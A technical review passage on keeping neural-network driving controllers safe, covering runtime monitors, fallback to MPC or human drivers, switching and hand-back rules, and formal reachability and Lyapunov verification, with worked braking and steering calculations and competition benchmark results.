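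An early alarm does not help if the car then responds badly. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) examined 30 simulated failures that a runtime monitor did not prevent, and most happened after the monitor had triggered the fallback.

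## Returning control to the expert in time

Expert fallback hands control from the network to the MPC or a human driver. A monitor detects a problem, a rule determines whether it is serious, the car switches controllers, and the expert brings the car back to safety. The network keeps driving until the switch is complete, so every delay before then makes the expert's task harder.

Let R be the expert's recoverable region, meaning all states from which the expert can keep the car within its limits from then on. If the alarm comes at time t and the expert's first command takes effect τ seconds later, the fallback is safe only if

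x(t + τ) lies in R

It is not enough for the car to be in R when the alarm sounds.

### How early the alarm has to come

Suppose a car approaches a stationary obstacle at speed v, and the expert can only brake, with deceleration b. The alarm has to come at a distance of at least

vτ + v²/2b

At 20 metres per second, a car travels 6 metres during a 0.3-second delay and another 33 metres while braking to a stop at 6 metres per second squared. If the alarm comes 30 metres before an obstacle, the car hits it at about 38 kilometres per hour. Even with no delay, the impact speed would be about 23 kilometres per hour.

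An expert that can also steer has a larger recoverable region. By accelerating sideways at 6 metres per second squared, first in one direction and then in the other, the car can move over by 2 metres in 1.15 seconds. It travels 23 metres forward in that time, or 29 including the delay. The same alarm at 30 metres would then be just early enough, provided the next lane is free and the tyres have the assumed grip.

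Some states lead to failure even if an expert takes control. Zheng and colleagues call these states the inevitable failure set and point out that a fallback cannot prevent failure if detection comes after the car has entered the set.

### Learning the threshold

An uncertainty monitor returns control to the expert when the estimated uncertainty exceeds a threshold. A low threshold gives the expert more time but causes more false alarms. Engineers often set the threshold by hand, but in *Safe end-to-end imitation learning for model predictive control* (2018), Lee, Saigol and Theodorou had an algorithm learn it.

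The network steers from camera images. The expert is an MPC that runs 40 to 60 times a second and has full information about the vehicle's state. The network outputs a command and an uncertainty, which combines dropout sampling with a learned noise estimate. If the uncertainty exceeds a threshold, the MPC takes over.

They chose the threshold with the cross-entropy method, a search procedure that works as follows:

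1. Draw several thresholds from a normal distribution.
2. Try each one in a simulated run in which something unfamiliar happens, and add up the reward.
3. Keep the thresholds with the highest rewards, fit a new normal distribution to them, and return to step 1.

After the unfamiliar event, each step with the network in control earns one point. A successful run, whichever controller completes it, earns a further T points, where T is the maximum number of steps. The expert generally does better than the network, so without the points for keeping the network active, the optimiser would set the threshold to zero and always use the expert.

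This reward favours late switching because, among successful runs, it gives the highest score to the one in which the network stayed in control longest. The learned threshold therefore leaves little margin for an obstacle that requires a quicker reaction. The reward also gives little weight to avoiding failure. In a run of 1,000 steps, raising the probability of success by one percentage point adds 10 points on average, the same as keeping the network in control for 10 more steps, or 0.2 seconds at 50 steps a second. A larger reward for success would correct this, but an engineer would have to choose its size by hand.

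Lee and colleagues first tested the method on a simulated cart that must swing up and balance a pole. In one version, the network knew the full state, and they changed the cart's mass during the run from 1.0 to 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3. The learned thresholds lay between those that led to success and those that led to failure, as expected with a reward for switching late.

In the other version, the network saw only images of the cart and had to infer its speed. The disturbance was a new object in the image. Larger objects produced more uncertainty. The uncertainty was also extremely sensitive to the object's colour when the images were in colour, so Lee and colleagues converted them to greyscale. This suggests the monitor responded to how unusual the image looked, which is only loosely related to danger.

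The driving test used a simulated one-fifth-scale rally car at 5 metres per second. The network controlled only the steering, using images of 80 by 160 pixels. It drove the familiar track without difficulty. When an unfamiliar kind of obstacle came into view, the uncertainty rose and the MPC took over in time to avoid it. However, Lee and colleagues give no success rate in the text and report that the uncertainty increased "far later than would be ideal".

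The obstacle's size in the image may explain the delay. If the vehicle takes 0.3 seconds to start braking and then slows at 6 metres per second squared, the alarm has to come 3.6 metres from the obstacle at 5 metres per second, and 39 metres from it at 20 metres per second. In a camera view 90° wide, an obstacle 2 metres across fills about 44 of the 160 pixel columns at 3.6 metres, but only 4 at 39 metres. A monitor that reacts mainly to large unfamiliar objects could therefore work well at the test speed and fail at four times that speed. Lee and colleagues suggest models that predict how the uncertainty will develop.

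### Switching on the car's state

The Simplex architecture dates from the 1990s and does not need an uncertainty estimate. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) describes an unverified advanced controller that normally runs the system and a decision module that can switch to a baseline controller. Engineers certify only the decision module and the baseline controller in advance.

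The decision module has to switch before the system leaves the baseline controller's recoverable region, R. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes a common rule in which the module switches when the state leaves a smaller region, made by shrinking R by the furthest the state can move in one time step. For the braking car, R contains the states in which the obstacle is at least v²/2b away. If the module checks every 0.02 seconds and the switch takes another 0.3 seconds, a car moving at 20 metres per second needs a margin of 6.4 metres. The margin also has to allow for the network speeding up before the switch is complete. If the network accelerated the car at 2 metres per second squared during those 0.3 seconds, the braking distance would grow by 2 metres.

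The baseline controller can be much simpler than the network. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) stresses that the two controllers do not need equivalent functions. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives the example of Auto GCAS, which keeps aircraft from hitting the ground. Its safety controller performs a predefined roll and pull-up. For a car, the baseline could be an MPC that only brakes and keeps the car in its lane.

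An MPC is awkward to certify in advance because it decides by solving optimisation problems. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) proved in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* that checks during operation can replace that certification, even if the baseline controller sometimes proposes unsafe commands. Hose and colleagues use a similar idea in their stored backup plans.

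In traffic, the decision module also has to predict what other road users will do. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) describes a design that computes the reachable set of the controlled car under the network's command. The design switches controllers if that set touches an obstacle or the predicted positions of another car. The prediction assumes that the other car keeps its speed and direction for a short time, so if that car brakes hard, the switch may come too late.

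A state-based switch and an uncertainty-based switch catch different failures. If the network steers out of the lane with low uncertainty, the state-based switch can catch it because the state approaches the edge of R. The uncertainty-based switch can help when glare makes the car's estimated position wrong, since uncertainty may rise even while the state looks safe. A car could use both and hand control to the expert at the first alarm, but this would cause more false alarms.

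### An expert that is ready to drive

Lee and colleagues' expert had perfect state information, and it avoided an obstacle the network had never seen. In a real car, the MPC needs sensors that detect the obstacle. If glare on the camera triggers the alarm and the MPC uses the same camera, as in Vu and colleagues' car, the MPC receives a wrong lateral error and steers as if the car were in a different position. To be useful after such a failure, the expert needs at least one source of information the failure doesn't affect.

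The expert also needs time to compute, and its slowness may be the reason for replacing it. Running the MPC continuously in the background keeps it ready but loses much of the saving in power and processing. Lee and colleagues intend their method for long missions on which the expert cannot run all the time. If the MPC is not already running, the time it takes to compute its first solution adds to the delay. At 20 metres per second, the vehicle travels another 14 centimetres if that takes 7 milliseconds, or 20 metres if it takes a second.

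The MPC's first solution may also take unusually long to compute. Lee and colleagues' solver starts from a sequence of commands and improves it over a few iterations. When the MPC runs continuously, its previous plan, shifted by one step, is a good starting point. An MPC that has been idle has no previous plan, and the network's recent commands may be a poor substitute because the network is performing poorly. Running the MPC occasionally in the background would keep a reasonably recent plan available.

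Even a fast MPC may find no solution in difficult situations. In *Safety-oriented Dynamic Path Planning for Automated Vehicles*, Emam and Gerdts (2025) simulated a car that had to pass between two obstacles on opposite sides of the road. An ordinary MPC failed at the first sharp manoeuvre. A version that could also fall back on the previous plan got further but failed at the narrowest point.

Two versions succeeded. One first solved the problem without the obstacles, then narrowed the permitted corridor in 20 steps, starting each solve from the previous solution. Whenever the main problem had no solution, the other version switched to a separate problem that only brings the car to a stop. They averaged 24 and 45 milliseconds per solution on a laptop processor. The simulation showed that the methods find solutions, but not that they always find them in time, because it limited the number of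 solver iterations without enforcing a deadline.

An expert that needs less computation is sometimes sufficient. Qi, Aori and colleagues (2025), in *Situation-Aware Interactive MPC Switching for Autonomous Driving*, trained a neural network to choose among three MPCs when a car merges in front of or behind another. The simplest MPC plans for the worst the other driver might do. The second considers several possible reactions, and the third, which needs the most computation, can also probe the other driver's intentions, for example by briefly accelerating. Training penalised choosing an MPC that was too simple more heavily than choosing one that was too complex.

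The classifier made the right choice in 94.5% of test cases. The results below are averages over 600 simulated merges, none of which ended in a collision.

| Controller | Share of steps when switching | Computing time (s) | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case MPC | 56.3% | 0.047 | 578.8 |
| MPC with reactions | 42.3% | 0.431 | 109.7 |
| MPC with probing | 1.4% | 1.148 | 68.9 |
| Switching among the three | | 0.313 | 72.3 |

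Switching cut the average computing time by 73% with little loss of performance. But the average was still six times the controller's time step of 0.05 seconds, and the longest computing time did not improve, because the classifier still selects the slowest MPC when the interaction is most difficult. Only the worst-case MPC had an average computing time within the time step. It drove very cautiously, but that matters less in a fallback that is rarely active. The expert that takes over in an emergency can therefore be different from the one the network learned from.

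### When the car is already sliding

An MPC can fail to recover a vehicle from many states where recovery is physically possible. In *Race to Recovery*, Ilie, Cabral and Givigi (2026) placed a simulated car in 294 loss-of-control states, with the car pointing up to 80° away from its direction of travel. A real-time MPC recovered the car from 43 of these states, a simple path-tracking controller from 38, and a neural network from 109. The network had first learned to race, including controlled drifting, and then to recover from slides.

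The percentages mean little in absolute terms, because Ilie and colleagues extended the range of states until no controller could recover from the most extreme ones. The MPC also used a simplified tyre model because the full one was too slow for real-time use. The simplified model ignored how driving and braking forces reduce the grip left for steering. Ilie and colleagues do not claim that their network would beat the best MPC designed for drifting. But an MPC built for ordinary lane keeping would probably have similar limits, so a monitor has to hand control to it before the car begins to slide.

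Another option is to keep a separate controller for recovering from slides. Ilie and colleagues tested one on a one-tenth-scale car, where it recovered in half of its runs from the hardest of three starting states. The path-tracking controller failed in all 30 of its runs from that state. But the recovery controller is also a neural network with no formal guarantee, so using it as the fallback adds a second network to verify.

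### Handing control back to the network

After a false alarm or a successful recovery, the system needs a rule for when the network may drive again. The traditional Simplex architecture never returns control to the network, as Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) explain in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, so a single false alarm would limit a car to the baseline controller for the rest of the trip. Their design allows control to return to the network and can retrain it in operation. Without retraining, the expert may recentre the car and hand control back to a network that makes the same mistake at the next similar bend.

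With a single threshold, small fluctuations can switch control back and forth many times a second. If the network commands 3° left and the expert 1° right, the wheels may swing between the two. Frequent switching can make a car unstable even when each controller is stable on its own.

A minimum holding time prevents this. Give each controller its own Lyapunov function, and suppose that each function falls by a factor of e^(−cs) over s seconds while its controller drives. At a switch, the value can jump by a factor of up to μ, because the two functions measure the error differently. The error still shrinks over time if each controller keeps control for longer than

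ln μ / c

With μ = 2 and c = 1 per second, the holding time is 0.7 seconds. An alarm should return control to the expert without waiting, so the holding time can apply only to the expert. The expert must then keep control for 1.4 seconds to make up for two jumps.

*Causal Scene Narration* (2026) describes a driving supervisor with a minimum holding time, but its switching rules never fired in the benchmark, so the test provides no evidence about the switching. Any benefit came from limits the supervisor placed on steering and throttle during normal driving.

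Using different thresholds for taking over and handing back control also reduces repeated switching. *Recoverability policy editing for closed-loop safety in autonomous driving* (Guan and Li, 2026) does this, and its interventions aim to return the car to a state from which the original network can drive safely on its own. One learned function, F, estimates whether the car is in such a state, and another, G, estimates how quickly it could safely get back to one. A second network starts correcting the original network's plan when F falls below 0.3 and G is at least 0.1, and stops only when F exceeds 0.9.

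In one simulation based on recorded traffic, a car approached a red light as another vehicle entered its path from the side. Under the original network, the car braked and collided. The correcting network intervened three times, for 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 seconds, and made the car accelerate past the other vehicle. When either of the first two interventions was removed, the car crashed. Without the third, the smallest gap shrank from 53 to 45 centimetres. A fallback that could only brake would probably not have helped.

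The original network collided or left the road in 244 of 1,708 simulated scenarios. The corrections prevented 117 of these failures but caused 13 in scenarios that had been safe, leaving 140. Retraining the whole network on the same data prevented almost as many of the original failures but made about 40% of the previously safe scenarios unsafe. Limiting changes to the states that needed them preserved the network's abilities better. However, Guan and Li's safety guarantee applies to the exact sets of safe and recoverable states, while their implementation uses learned estimates of both.

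*AutoAgent0* uses an explicit check instead of learned thresholds. When a recovery manoeuvre ends, the network resumes control only if one of its proposals passes the check. Otherwise, the system plans another recovery.

### Fallbacks tested in traffic

*SafetyNet* (Vitelli, Chang and colleagues, 2021) reports the best-known road test of a fallback for a neural planner. The network learned from 300 hours of human driving. Before the car follows a planned path, a rule-based layer checks that the path is physically possible, obeys traffic rules and avoids the predicted positions of other road users. If the path fails, the layer generates simple alternatives, such as keeping a distance or making an emergency stop. From those that pass the same checks, it selects the one closest to the network's plan. The design uses neither an uncertainty monitor nor MPC.

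In simulation, the fallback cut collisions by 95%, from 91.5 to 4.6 per 1,000 miles. Close calls fell by 40%, but cases of overly passive driving rose by 29.5%. The collision rate with the fallback stayed low even for networks trained on little data, which is good evidence that the fallback doesn't depend on a good network. There was still one collision every 217 miles, counting any approach to within 5 centimetres of an obstacle, a road user or the road's edge. In one failure, the network had brought the car close to the centre line just as an oncoming vehicle suddenly changed speed, and the fallback could no longer keep a comfortable distance. Each earlier path had passed the checks, but together they had left the fallback too little room.

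The car also drove more than 150 miles in San Francisco with human safety drivers, and the fallback controlled it about 7.9% of the time. The simulated collision rate implies only 0.7 collisions over 150 miles, so the road test was too short to confirm it. The test did show that the car could switch between the two planners in dense city traffic.

In *Towards Safer Autonomous Driving in an Open World*, Janssen, Braat and colleagues (2026) used an MPC as the fallback. Their system uses nearby objects, lane markings and right-of-way rules to calculate the risk along the network's planned path. If the risk exceeds a threshold at any point on the path, the MPC takes over and looks for a path with less risk. They tested the system on 160 simulated scenarios in which a car or an ambulance runs a red light.

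| Collisions in 160 runs | Original network | Original network with MPC fallback | Newer network without fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the other vehicle | 48 | 5 | 8 |
| With trees or fences | 0 | 7 | 0 |

The fallback reduced collisions with the other vehicle by 89%, but it reduced all collisions by only 75%. All seven crashes into trees or fences happened after the MPC had steered away from the other vehicle. The MPC's path required a sharper turn than the car could make then, and the car drifted off the road. In one of these cases, the MPC took over but could find only a path that hit a fence. Either the car was already outside the MPC's recoverable region at the switch, or the MPC had misjudged what the car could do. Janssen and colleagues point to a mismatch between the steering angle the MPC planned and the one the low-level controller carried out.

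The newer network had fewer collisions in total, so in these scenarios a better network helped more than adding a fallback to the old one. The study didn't test the newer network with the fallback.

The experiment also leaves out much of the timing problem. The system ran slower than real time, so the simulator paused while it finished its calculations. The simulator also supplied some information about other vehicles directly. The network's path extended only 12.5 metres ahead. At the MPC's top speed of 15 metres per second, the car would need 14 metres to stop even at maximum braking of 8 metres per second squared, so a check of that path could detect an obstacle too late for the car to stop.

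### Handing over to a driver or stopping

The expert can also be a human driver, who may understand a situation that no controller on board can handle. But a driver who has been doing something else has to look up, understand the situation and take the wheel. If this takes 5 seconds, a car at 20 metres per second travels 100 metres before the driver begins to act, and needs another 33 metres to stop. The ensembles in Grewal and colleagues' lane-keeping simulations detected most failures several seconds in advance, which might be enough for an attentive driver on an open road but does not help when another car suddenly cuts in.

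A rushed takeover can itself be dangerous. Zheng and colleagues describe systems that estimate the driver's intention and the current risk to decide whether a takeover would be safe. Another system, for tyre blowouts, divides the steering between the driver and the car according to how panicked the driver seems. A car with no driver on standby needs a fallback that doesn't depend on one.

That fallback is a minimal-risk manoeuvre. Zheng and colleagues define it as valid if it stays safe at every step and reaches a minimal risk condition in finite time. Keeping the car safe until it stops can be difficult if the manoeuvre needs the failed component. One design they mention therefore stops the car using only wheel-speed and steering-angle sensors, in case a power failure disables all external positioning. Such a car can follow a remembered path but cannot avoid an obstacle that appears on it.

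The last fallback often has the weakest assurance. For example, when *AutoAgent0* finds no acceptable path, it brakes whether or not the braking trajectory would pass the check required of its other manoeuvres. This is reasonable when nothing better is available, but braking may still lead to a collision.

Each fallback the car tries leaves less time and distance for the next. If a car holds its speed at 20 metres per second while it waits 5 seconds for a driver to take over, then brakes at 6 metres per second squared, it needs 133 metres to stop. If it brakes gently at 2 metres per second squared during the wait, then at 6, it needs only 83 metres.

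## Verifying the network and the vehicle together

Besides providing a fallback for when something goes wrong, engineers can also try to prove, before the car drives, that the network will never steer it into a dangerous state. Checking the network alone is not enough, because a bound on one output gives little information about where the car will be a hundred commands later.

Suppose a car with 2.7 metres between its axles travels at 30 metres per second on a straight road, and a proof shows that the network never steers more than 0.1° to either side. If the network steers 0.1° left for 100 commands in a row, the car moves about 1.2 metres sideways in two seconds. If it alternates between 0.1° left and 0.1° right, the car hardly leaves its path. Both sequences stay within the bound. Which one occurs depends on how the car's motion changes the network's next input, so the proof has to model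 the car's motion as well as the network.

### Following a set of states

Reachability analysis simulates a whole set of states at once instead of a single state:

1. Choose a set that contains every permitted starting state, such as a box with a range for each state variable.
2. Calculate bounds on the commands that the network can give for states in the set.
3. Apply the vehicle model to these states and commands, and enclose all the results in a new set.
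4. Check the new set against the limits, then return to step 2.

If no enclosure crosses a limit, the car stays within its limits from every starting state until the last step. The enclosures are usually larger than the true reachable sets (over-approximation), so an enclosure that crosses a limit doesn't prove that the car can.

A small example shows how over-approximation can ruin a proof. Let the car's lateral offset x, in metres, obey x⁺ = x + u. The network has two rectified linear neurons and computes

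u = −0.5 max(0, x) + 0.5 max(0, −x)

This equals −0.5x, so the offset halves at every step. The car starts within 0.4 metres of the centre and has 0.85 metres of room on each side.

The simplest method treats each quantity as an independent interval. If x lies between −0.4 and 0.4, u lies between −0.2 and 0.2, so x + u lies between −0.6 and 0.6. In the second step, u lies between −0.3 and 0.3, so x + u lies between −0.9 and 0.9. This interval extends beyond the lane, so the proof fails even though the controller is safe. The intervals grow because the method combines an offset of 0.4 with a command of +0.2, which the network gives only at an offset of −0.4.

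Linear bounds preserve much of this link between state and command. For inputs z between −a and a, a rectified linear neuron's output lies between 0.5z and 0.5z + 0.5a. With a = 0.4, substituting these bounds into the network's formula gives

−0.5x − 0.1 ≤ u ≤ −0.5x + 0.1

and x + u lies within 0.1 of 0.5x. The new offset is therefore at most 0.3, and the same calculation gives 0.225 for the next step. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, describe a program that does this for large networks. It bounds every nonlinear operation by two linear functions and substitutes them backwards, from the output to the input. The vehicle model can be part of the same calculation.

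Splitting the starting set at zero removes the remaining error in this example. For offsets between 0 and 0.4, one neuron is always active and the other is always off, so the bounds are exact.

| Largest offset (m) | True | Intervals | Linear bounds | Linear bounds with splitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| After one step | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| After two steps | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.225 | 0.10 |

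When a car has several state variables, the analysis has another source of error, called wrapping. As the car turns, the set of its possible positions turns too, and an upright box around a tilted set includes corners that the car cannot reach. For example, the smallest upright box around a square rotated by 45° has twice the square's area. If the analysis draws a new box at every step, these corners become part of the next step's starting set.

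### What more precise methods cost

Splitting the starting set works with any of these methods, but the computation grows quickly with the number of state variables. Dividing each variable's range into ten parts gives 10,000 boxes to check for four variables and a million for six.

Taylor models reduce the need for splitting. They describe the state at a later time as a polynomial in the starting state, plus an interval that covers the remaining error. For a small heading angle θ, for example, cos θ is 1 − θ²/2 plus an error between 0 and θ⁴/24. The polynomial records how the variables depend on each other and can represent a curved set. However, a polynomial of degree three has up to 35 terms for four variables and 455 for twelve, and the error interval still grows with each step.

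A branch-and-bound program calculates bounds for a whole set. It divides the set only if the bounds are inconclusive, then repeats the calculation for each part. Li and colleagues report that a graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of parts at once. The program can also split on a neuron, treating its active and inactive cases separately. At worst, the number of cases doubles with every neuron.

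*Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) presents CLIPPER, a program that applies branch-and-bound to the network and vehicle together. It can split the set of states at the start or at any later step. On two test problems, splitting at later steps too made the final set's volume 1.4 to 1.7 times smaller than splitting only the starting set into the same number of parts, but took 15% to 25% longer. CLIPPER normally draws a new box at each step, which is quick. If a check fails, it instead calculates bounds that depend directly on the starting state.

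Zhang, Ruan and Xu (2023), in *Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Control Systems*, show that the whole closed loop has a Lipschitz constant and use it to search for the worst result over all starting states. Because they don't enclose the set of reachable states at every step, enclosure errors don't accumulate, but the search becomes harder with more state variables.

### Results from the yearly competition

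ARCH-COMP is a yearly friendly competition among verification programs. In its 2026 category for neural controllers, four programs attempted twelve benchmarks. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) gives the results. The table shows the vehicle benchmarks most relevant here and a quadrotor for comparison, with times for the programs that completed the proof.

| Benchmark | States | Hidden layers | Horizon | Training of the network | Time (s) |
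|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 6 | 5 of 20 neurons | 5 s, 50 steps | Linked to an MPC, details not given | 0.1–3.2 |
| Unicycle model of a car | 4 | 1 of 500 | 10 s, 50 steps | Imitation of an MPC | 7–11 |
| Robot avoiding an obstacle | 4 | 2 of 64 | 6 s, 30 steps | Ordinary reinforcement learning | 135–412 |
| Same robot | 4 | 2 of 64 | 6 s, 30 steps | Reinforcement learning on sets of states | 2–33 |
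| Quadrotor | 12 | 3 of 64 | 5 s, 50 steps | Not stated | 33–3,466 |

All four programs solved the cruise-control benchmark, in which the car ahead suddenly brakes and the following car must keep a distance of 10 metres plus 1.4 times its speed in metres per second. This test is very easy, because the following car could pass it without braking. At the start, the gap is at least 79 metres and the car ahead is about 2 metres per second faster. If the following car held its speed, the gap would still be about 67 metres when the test ends after 5 seconds, and the rule requires only 52. The proof therefore shows that the network does nothing badly wrong, but not that it brakes when it needs to. A 10-second test would be much better, because a car that held its speed would break the rule after about 6.6 seconds.

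The unicycle benchmark is the closest to this subject because its network imitates an MPC and controls both speed and direction. The proof shows that the car reaches a target region within 10 seconds, but only from a tiny starting set. If the units are metres and seconds, the set covers a square with sides of 5 centimetres, a heading range of 0.6° and a speed range of 1 centimetre per second. Covering one square metre, 10° and 1 metre per second would take about 700,000 such sets, or roughly two months of computing at the published run time of 7 seconds each. Many processors could share the work, and larger sets might also succeed, but the published run time is a misleading guide to how much computing a useful proof would need.

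In the robot benchmark, a network trained by reinforcement learning on sets, which uses whole sets of nearby states instead of single states, was far easier to verify. Verification time for one program, CORA, fell from 412 seconds to 2.3, and two other programs could verify only this network. Imitation training could probably use the same idea, because a command that varies little across a small set of states is easier to bound, however the network learned it.

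The benchmark networks have at most a thousand neurons and five hidden layers, and a lane-keeping network is well within that range. Costa Vianna and colleagues kept theirs small partly to make verification easier. For much larger networks, *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* (2025) proposes verifying a small tracking controller that follows the large network's plans. The large network can then have millions of neurons, because the proof concerns how the vehicle follows each plan.

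The number of steps may be a greater obstacle to verification than the size of the network. At 50 commands a second, 5 seconds of lane keeping takes 250 steps, five times as many as the cruise-control benchmark. A cart-pole benchmark also uses 0.02-second steps and runs for 10 seconds. Only CORA produced a proof for it, after shrinking each starting range to 40% of its original width, which leaves less than 3% of the original volume. Sasaki and colleagues suggest that the frequent interaction between network and plant makes the computed sets of reachable states grow.

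Other benchmarks also show that a proof can fail when nothing seems wrong with the controller. In a spacecraft-docking problem, simulations stayed stable while CORA's reachable sets grew enormously, and no program could prove the original requirement. For the quadrotor, the program JuliaReach needed starting ranges a hundred times narrower than the original, although simulations again suggested that the controller was correct.

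Newer methods are improving quickly on the easier problems. Akinwande and colleagues tested a version of the benchmarks in which the vehicle moves in discrete steps. CLIPPER verified cruise control in 0.5 seconds, while four other programs took 10 to 111 seconds and a fifth program was inconclusive. On the unicycle, CLIPPER took 79 seconds and CORA took 13. Akinwande and colleagues attribute CLIPPER's slower time to wrapping, because it uses upright boxes while CORA's sets can tilt with the car.

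### Proofs without a time limit

A reachability proof holds only over its time horizon, unless the final set lies inside a set already known to be safe. A Lyapunov function V removes this limit. Unlike the matrix conditions described earlier, neural verification allows V to be a network and the vehicle model to be nonlinear.

Ledesma Martin and Pauli (2026), in *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions*, train the controller and V in three phases:

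1. The controller learns to imitate a linear quadratic regulator, an expert that multiplies the state by fixed gains.
2. A second network learns a function V that falls along the controller's trajectories.
3. Both networks train together on states where V fails to fall. A verifier then checks the result, and any violations it finds go back into the training data.

The verifier divides the region into cells and calculates an upper bound on V(x⁺) − V(x) in each. If every bound is negative, V falls on every step that starts in the region. That alone doesn't prove stability, because the car could leave the region and enter states where the verifier hasn't checked that V falls. Ledesma Martin and Pauli therefore find c, the smallest value of V among the states outside the region that the car could reach in one step. If the car starts a step inside the region with V below c, it cannot reach any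 of those states, because V would have to rise. They therefore certify the states in the region where V is below c.

Ledesma Martin and Pauli tested this on a simulated car following a circle of radius 10 metres at 2 metres per second. The state consists of the distance from the path and the heading error, and the controller has 177 parameters. The checked region extended to 3 metres and 3 radians on either side. With the best neural design for V, the certified region covered 38% of the checked region on average, compared with 34% for an ordinary quadratic function. They then extended the checked region without retraining, and the quadratic function's certified region became 2.3 times as large as the neural one. The quadratic function also took about half the total time, 73 seconds instead of 156. For this car, there is little reason to prefer a neural Lyapunov function, although the neural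 version did much better on a pendulum.

The model also assumes that the tyres never slip. At full steering lock and 2 metres per second, the sideways acceleration is about 3.4 metres per second squared, which tyres can deliver on a dry road. At ten times that speed it would be a hundred times as high, and the tyres would slip. The proof leaves out a small neighbourhood of the target, where V changes too little for a reliable numerical check. Under some additional conditions, the car is guaranteed to end up close to the path, but not exactly on it.

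An engineer could start with a network that imitates an MPC instead of a linear regulator. The later phases would still change the network's commands to satisfy the stability condition, so the final network might not closely imitate the MPC.

Verification has become much faster. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers*, report that their method for continuous-time systems verified Lyapunov functions 40 to 10,000 times faster than dReal, a general solver for nonlinear inequalities. Their certified regions had 5 to 150,000 times the volume of those from earlier methods. The largest volume ratios probably reflect how small the earlier regions were as much as how large the new ones are.

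Some proofs replace the vehicle's equations with another network, which makes the whole loop easier to verify. A stability benchmark in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) does this for a quadrotor. *Control Invariant Sets for Neural Network Dynamical Systems* (2025) does it for lane keeping, with a network trained on a million samples from a bicycle model. The paper calculates sets of states from which suitable steering can keep the car in its lane forever, but leaves mismatch between the learned model and the vehicle to future work. Such a proof applies to the learned model. To extend it to the bicycle model, engineers have to bound the difference between the two models and include it as a disturbance. To extend it to a real car, they also have to bound the difference between the bicycle model and the car.

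### Uncertain grip, delay and speed

A proof can cover an uncertain parameter by following a range of values instead of one. In the earlier example, suppose the steering is between 20% weaker and 20% stronger than expected:

x⁺ = x + bu, with b between 0.8 and 1.2

With u = −0.5x, the offset shrinks to between 40% and 60% of its previous size at each step. After two steps, the largest possible offset is 0.144 metres instead of 0.10. The proof still succeeds, but by a smaller margin.

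Tyre grip varies much more than this. A car travelling at 20 metres per second needs about 23 metres to brake to a stop on a dry road with a friction coefficient of 0.9, but about 102 metres on ice with a coefficient of 0.2. A single proof for both surfaces has to allow 102 metres, so it would fail at following distances that are safe on a dry road. Separate proofs for dry and icy roads would be less restrictive, but the car would have to choose between them using an estimate of friction. If the estimate is wrong, the car may rely on the wrong proof.

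The range of possible movements also grows quickly with the range of speeds, because the same steering angle produces 2.25 times as much sideways acceleration at 30 metres per second as at 20. The cruise-control proof covers only cases where the following car starts at between 30 and 30.2 metres per second.

It also matters whether an uncertain quantity can change during the drive. The unicycle benchmark includes a disturbance of at most 0.0001 to the car's acceleration. JuliaReach's analysis models it as an unknown constant, which does not cover a disturbance that changes over time. This probably makes little difference for a disturbance so small. It could matter a great deal for wind, because gusts that alternate in time with the car's swaying can push it further than a steady wind of the same strength. *RNN Controller for Lane-Keeping Systems with Robustness and Safety Verification* (2023)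 includes uncertain vehicle dynamics and outside disturbances in the design of a recurrent network, which retains information from earlier inputs.

Delay can make a good controller unstable. Suppose u = −x in the example, so that one command removes the whole offset. If each command takes effect one step late, a car that starts 0.4 metres to the left reaches the centre, overshoots to 0.4 metres on the right, and keeps swinging between the two sides forever. A model that accounts for the delay must include in its state the commands that have not yet taken effect. A delay of 0.1 seconds at 50 commands a second adds five commands, which increases the number of lane-keeping states from four to nine.

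Assumptions about timing can reverse the result, as a single-pendulum benchmark shows. Its network was trained by behaviour cloning and updates its command every 0.05 seconds. Three programs in the 2026 competition proved that the pendulum meets its requirement. The fourth, immrax, assumes that the network reacts continuously, and found a violation. The requirement also fails in the discrete-time version that Akinwande and colleagues used. The network is the same in all three cases, so a proof under one timing assumption does not establish the result under another.

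### When the input is a camera image

The proofs so far assume that the network receives the car's state. If the network steers from camera images instead, a proof needs a description of all the images it could receive, and no simple description exists. An image of 80 by 160 pixels has 12,800 brightness values. A range for each value would define a box, but most images in the box would be meaningless noise. The box might also leave out the same road seen from 10 centimetres further left, because a small movement can change many pixels completely. Shadows, rain, worn markings and other vehicles also change the image, and no equation gives the image for each position of the car.

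The simplest substitute is to assume a bound on the perception error. If the camera system's estimate of the offset is wrong by e, the network in the example commands −0.5(x + e), and

x⁺ = 0.5x − 0.5e

If e never exceeds 0.1 metres, the offset eventually settles to within 0.1 metres of the centre. This calculation is easy and would suit the lane-keeping car of Vu and colleagues, whose software extracts the lane position and passes it to the controller. But the proof assumes that the bound holds for every image, and measurements on a million images support it only for similar ones. If the software mistakes a line of tar for a lane marking, the error may be a metre. A network that goes directly from image to steering may have no position estimate whose error could be bounded.

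Another approach trains a generative model, a network that produces an image from the car's position and a few further numbers for conditions such as lighting. Joining this model to the steering network gives one larger network that takes the position as input and that a verifier can analyse in the usual way. The proof then covers every image the model can produce, but not a fallen branch or low sun if the model never generates them. It is hard to show that a generative model covers everything a camera may see. The joined network may also be too large for current verifiers. *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* puts the practical limit for reachability analysis at hundreds of neurons.

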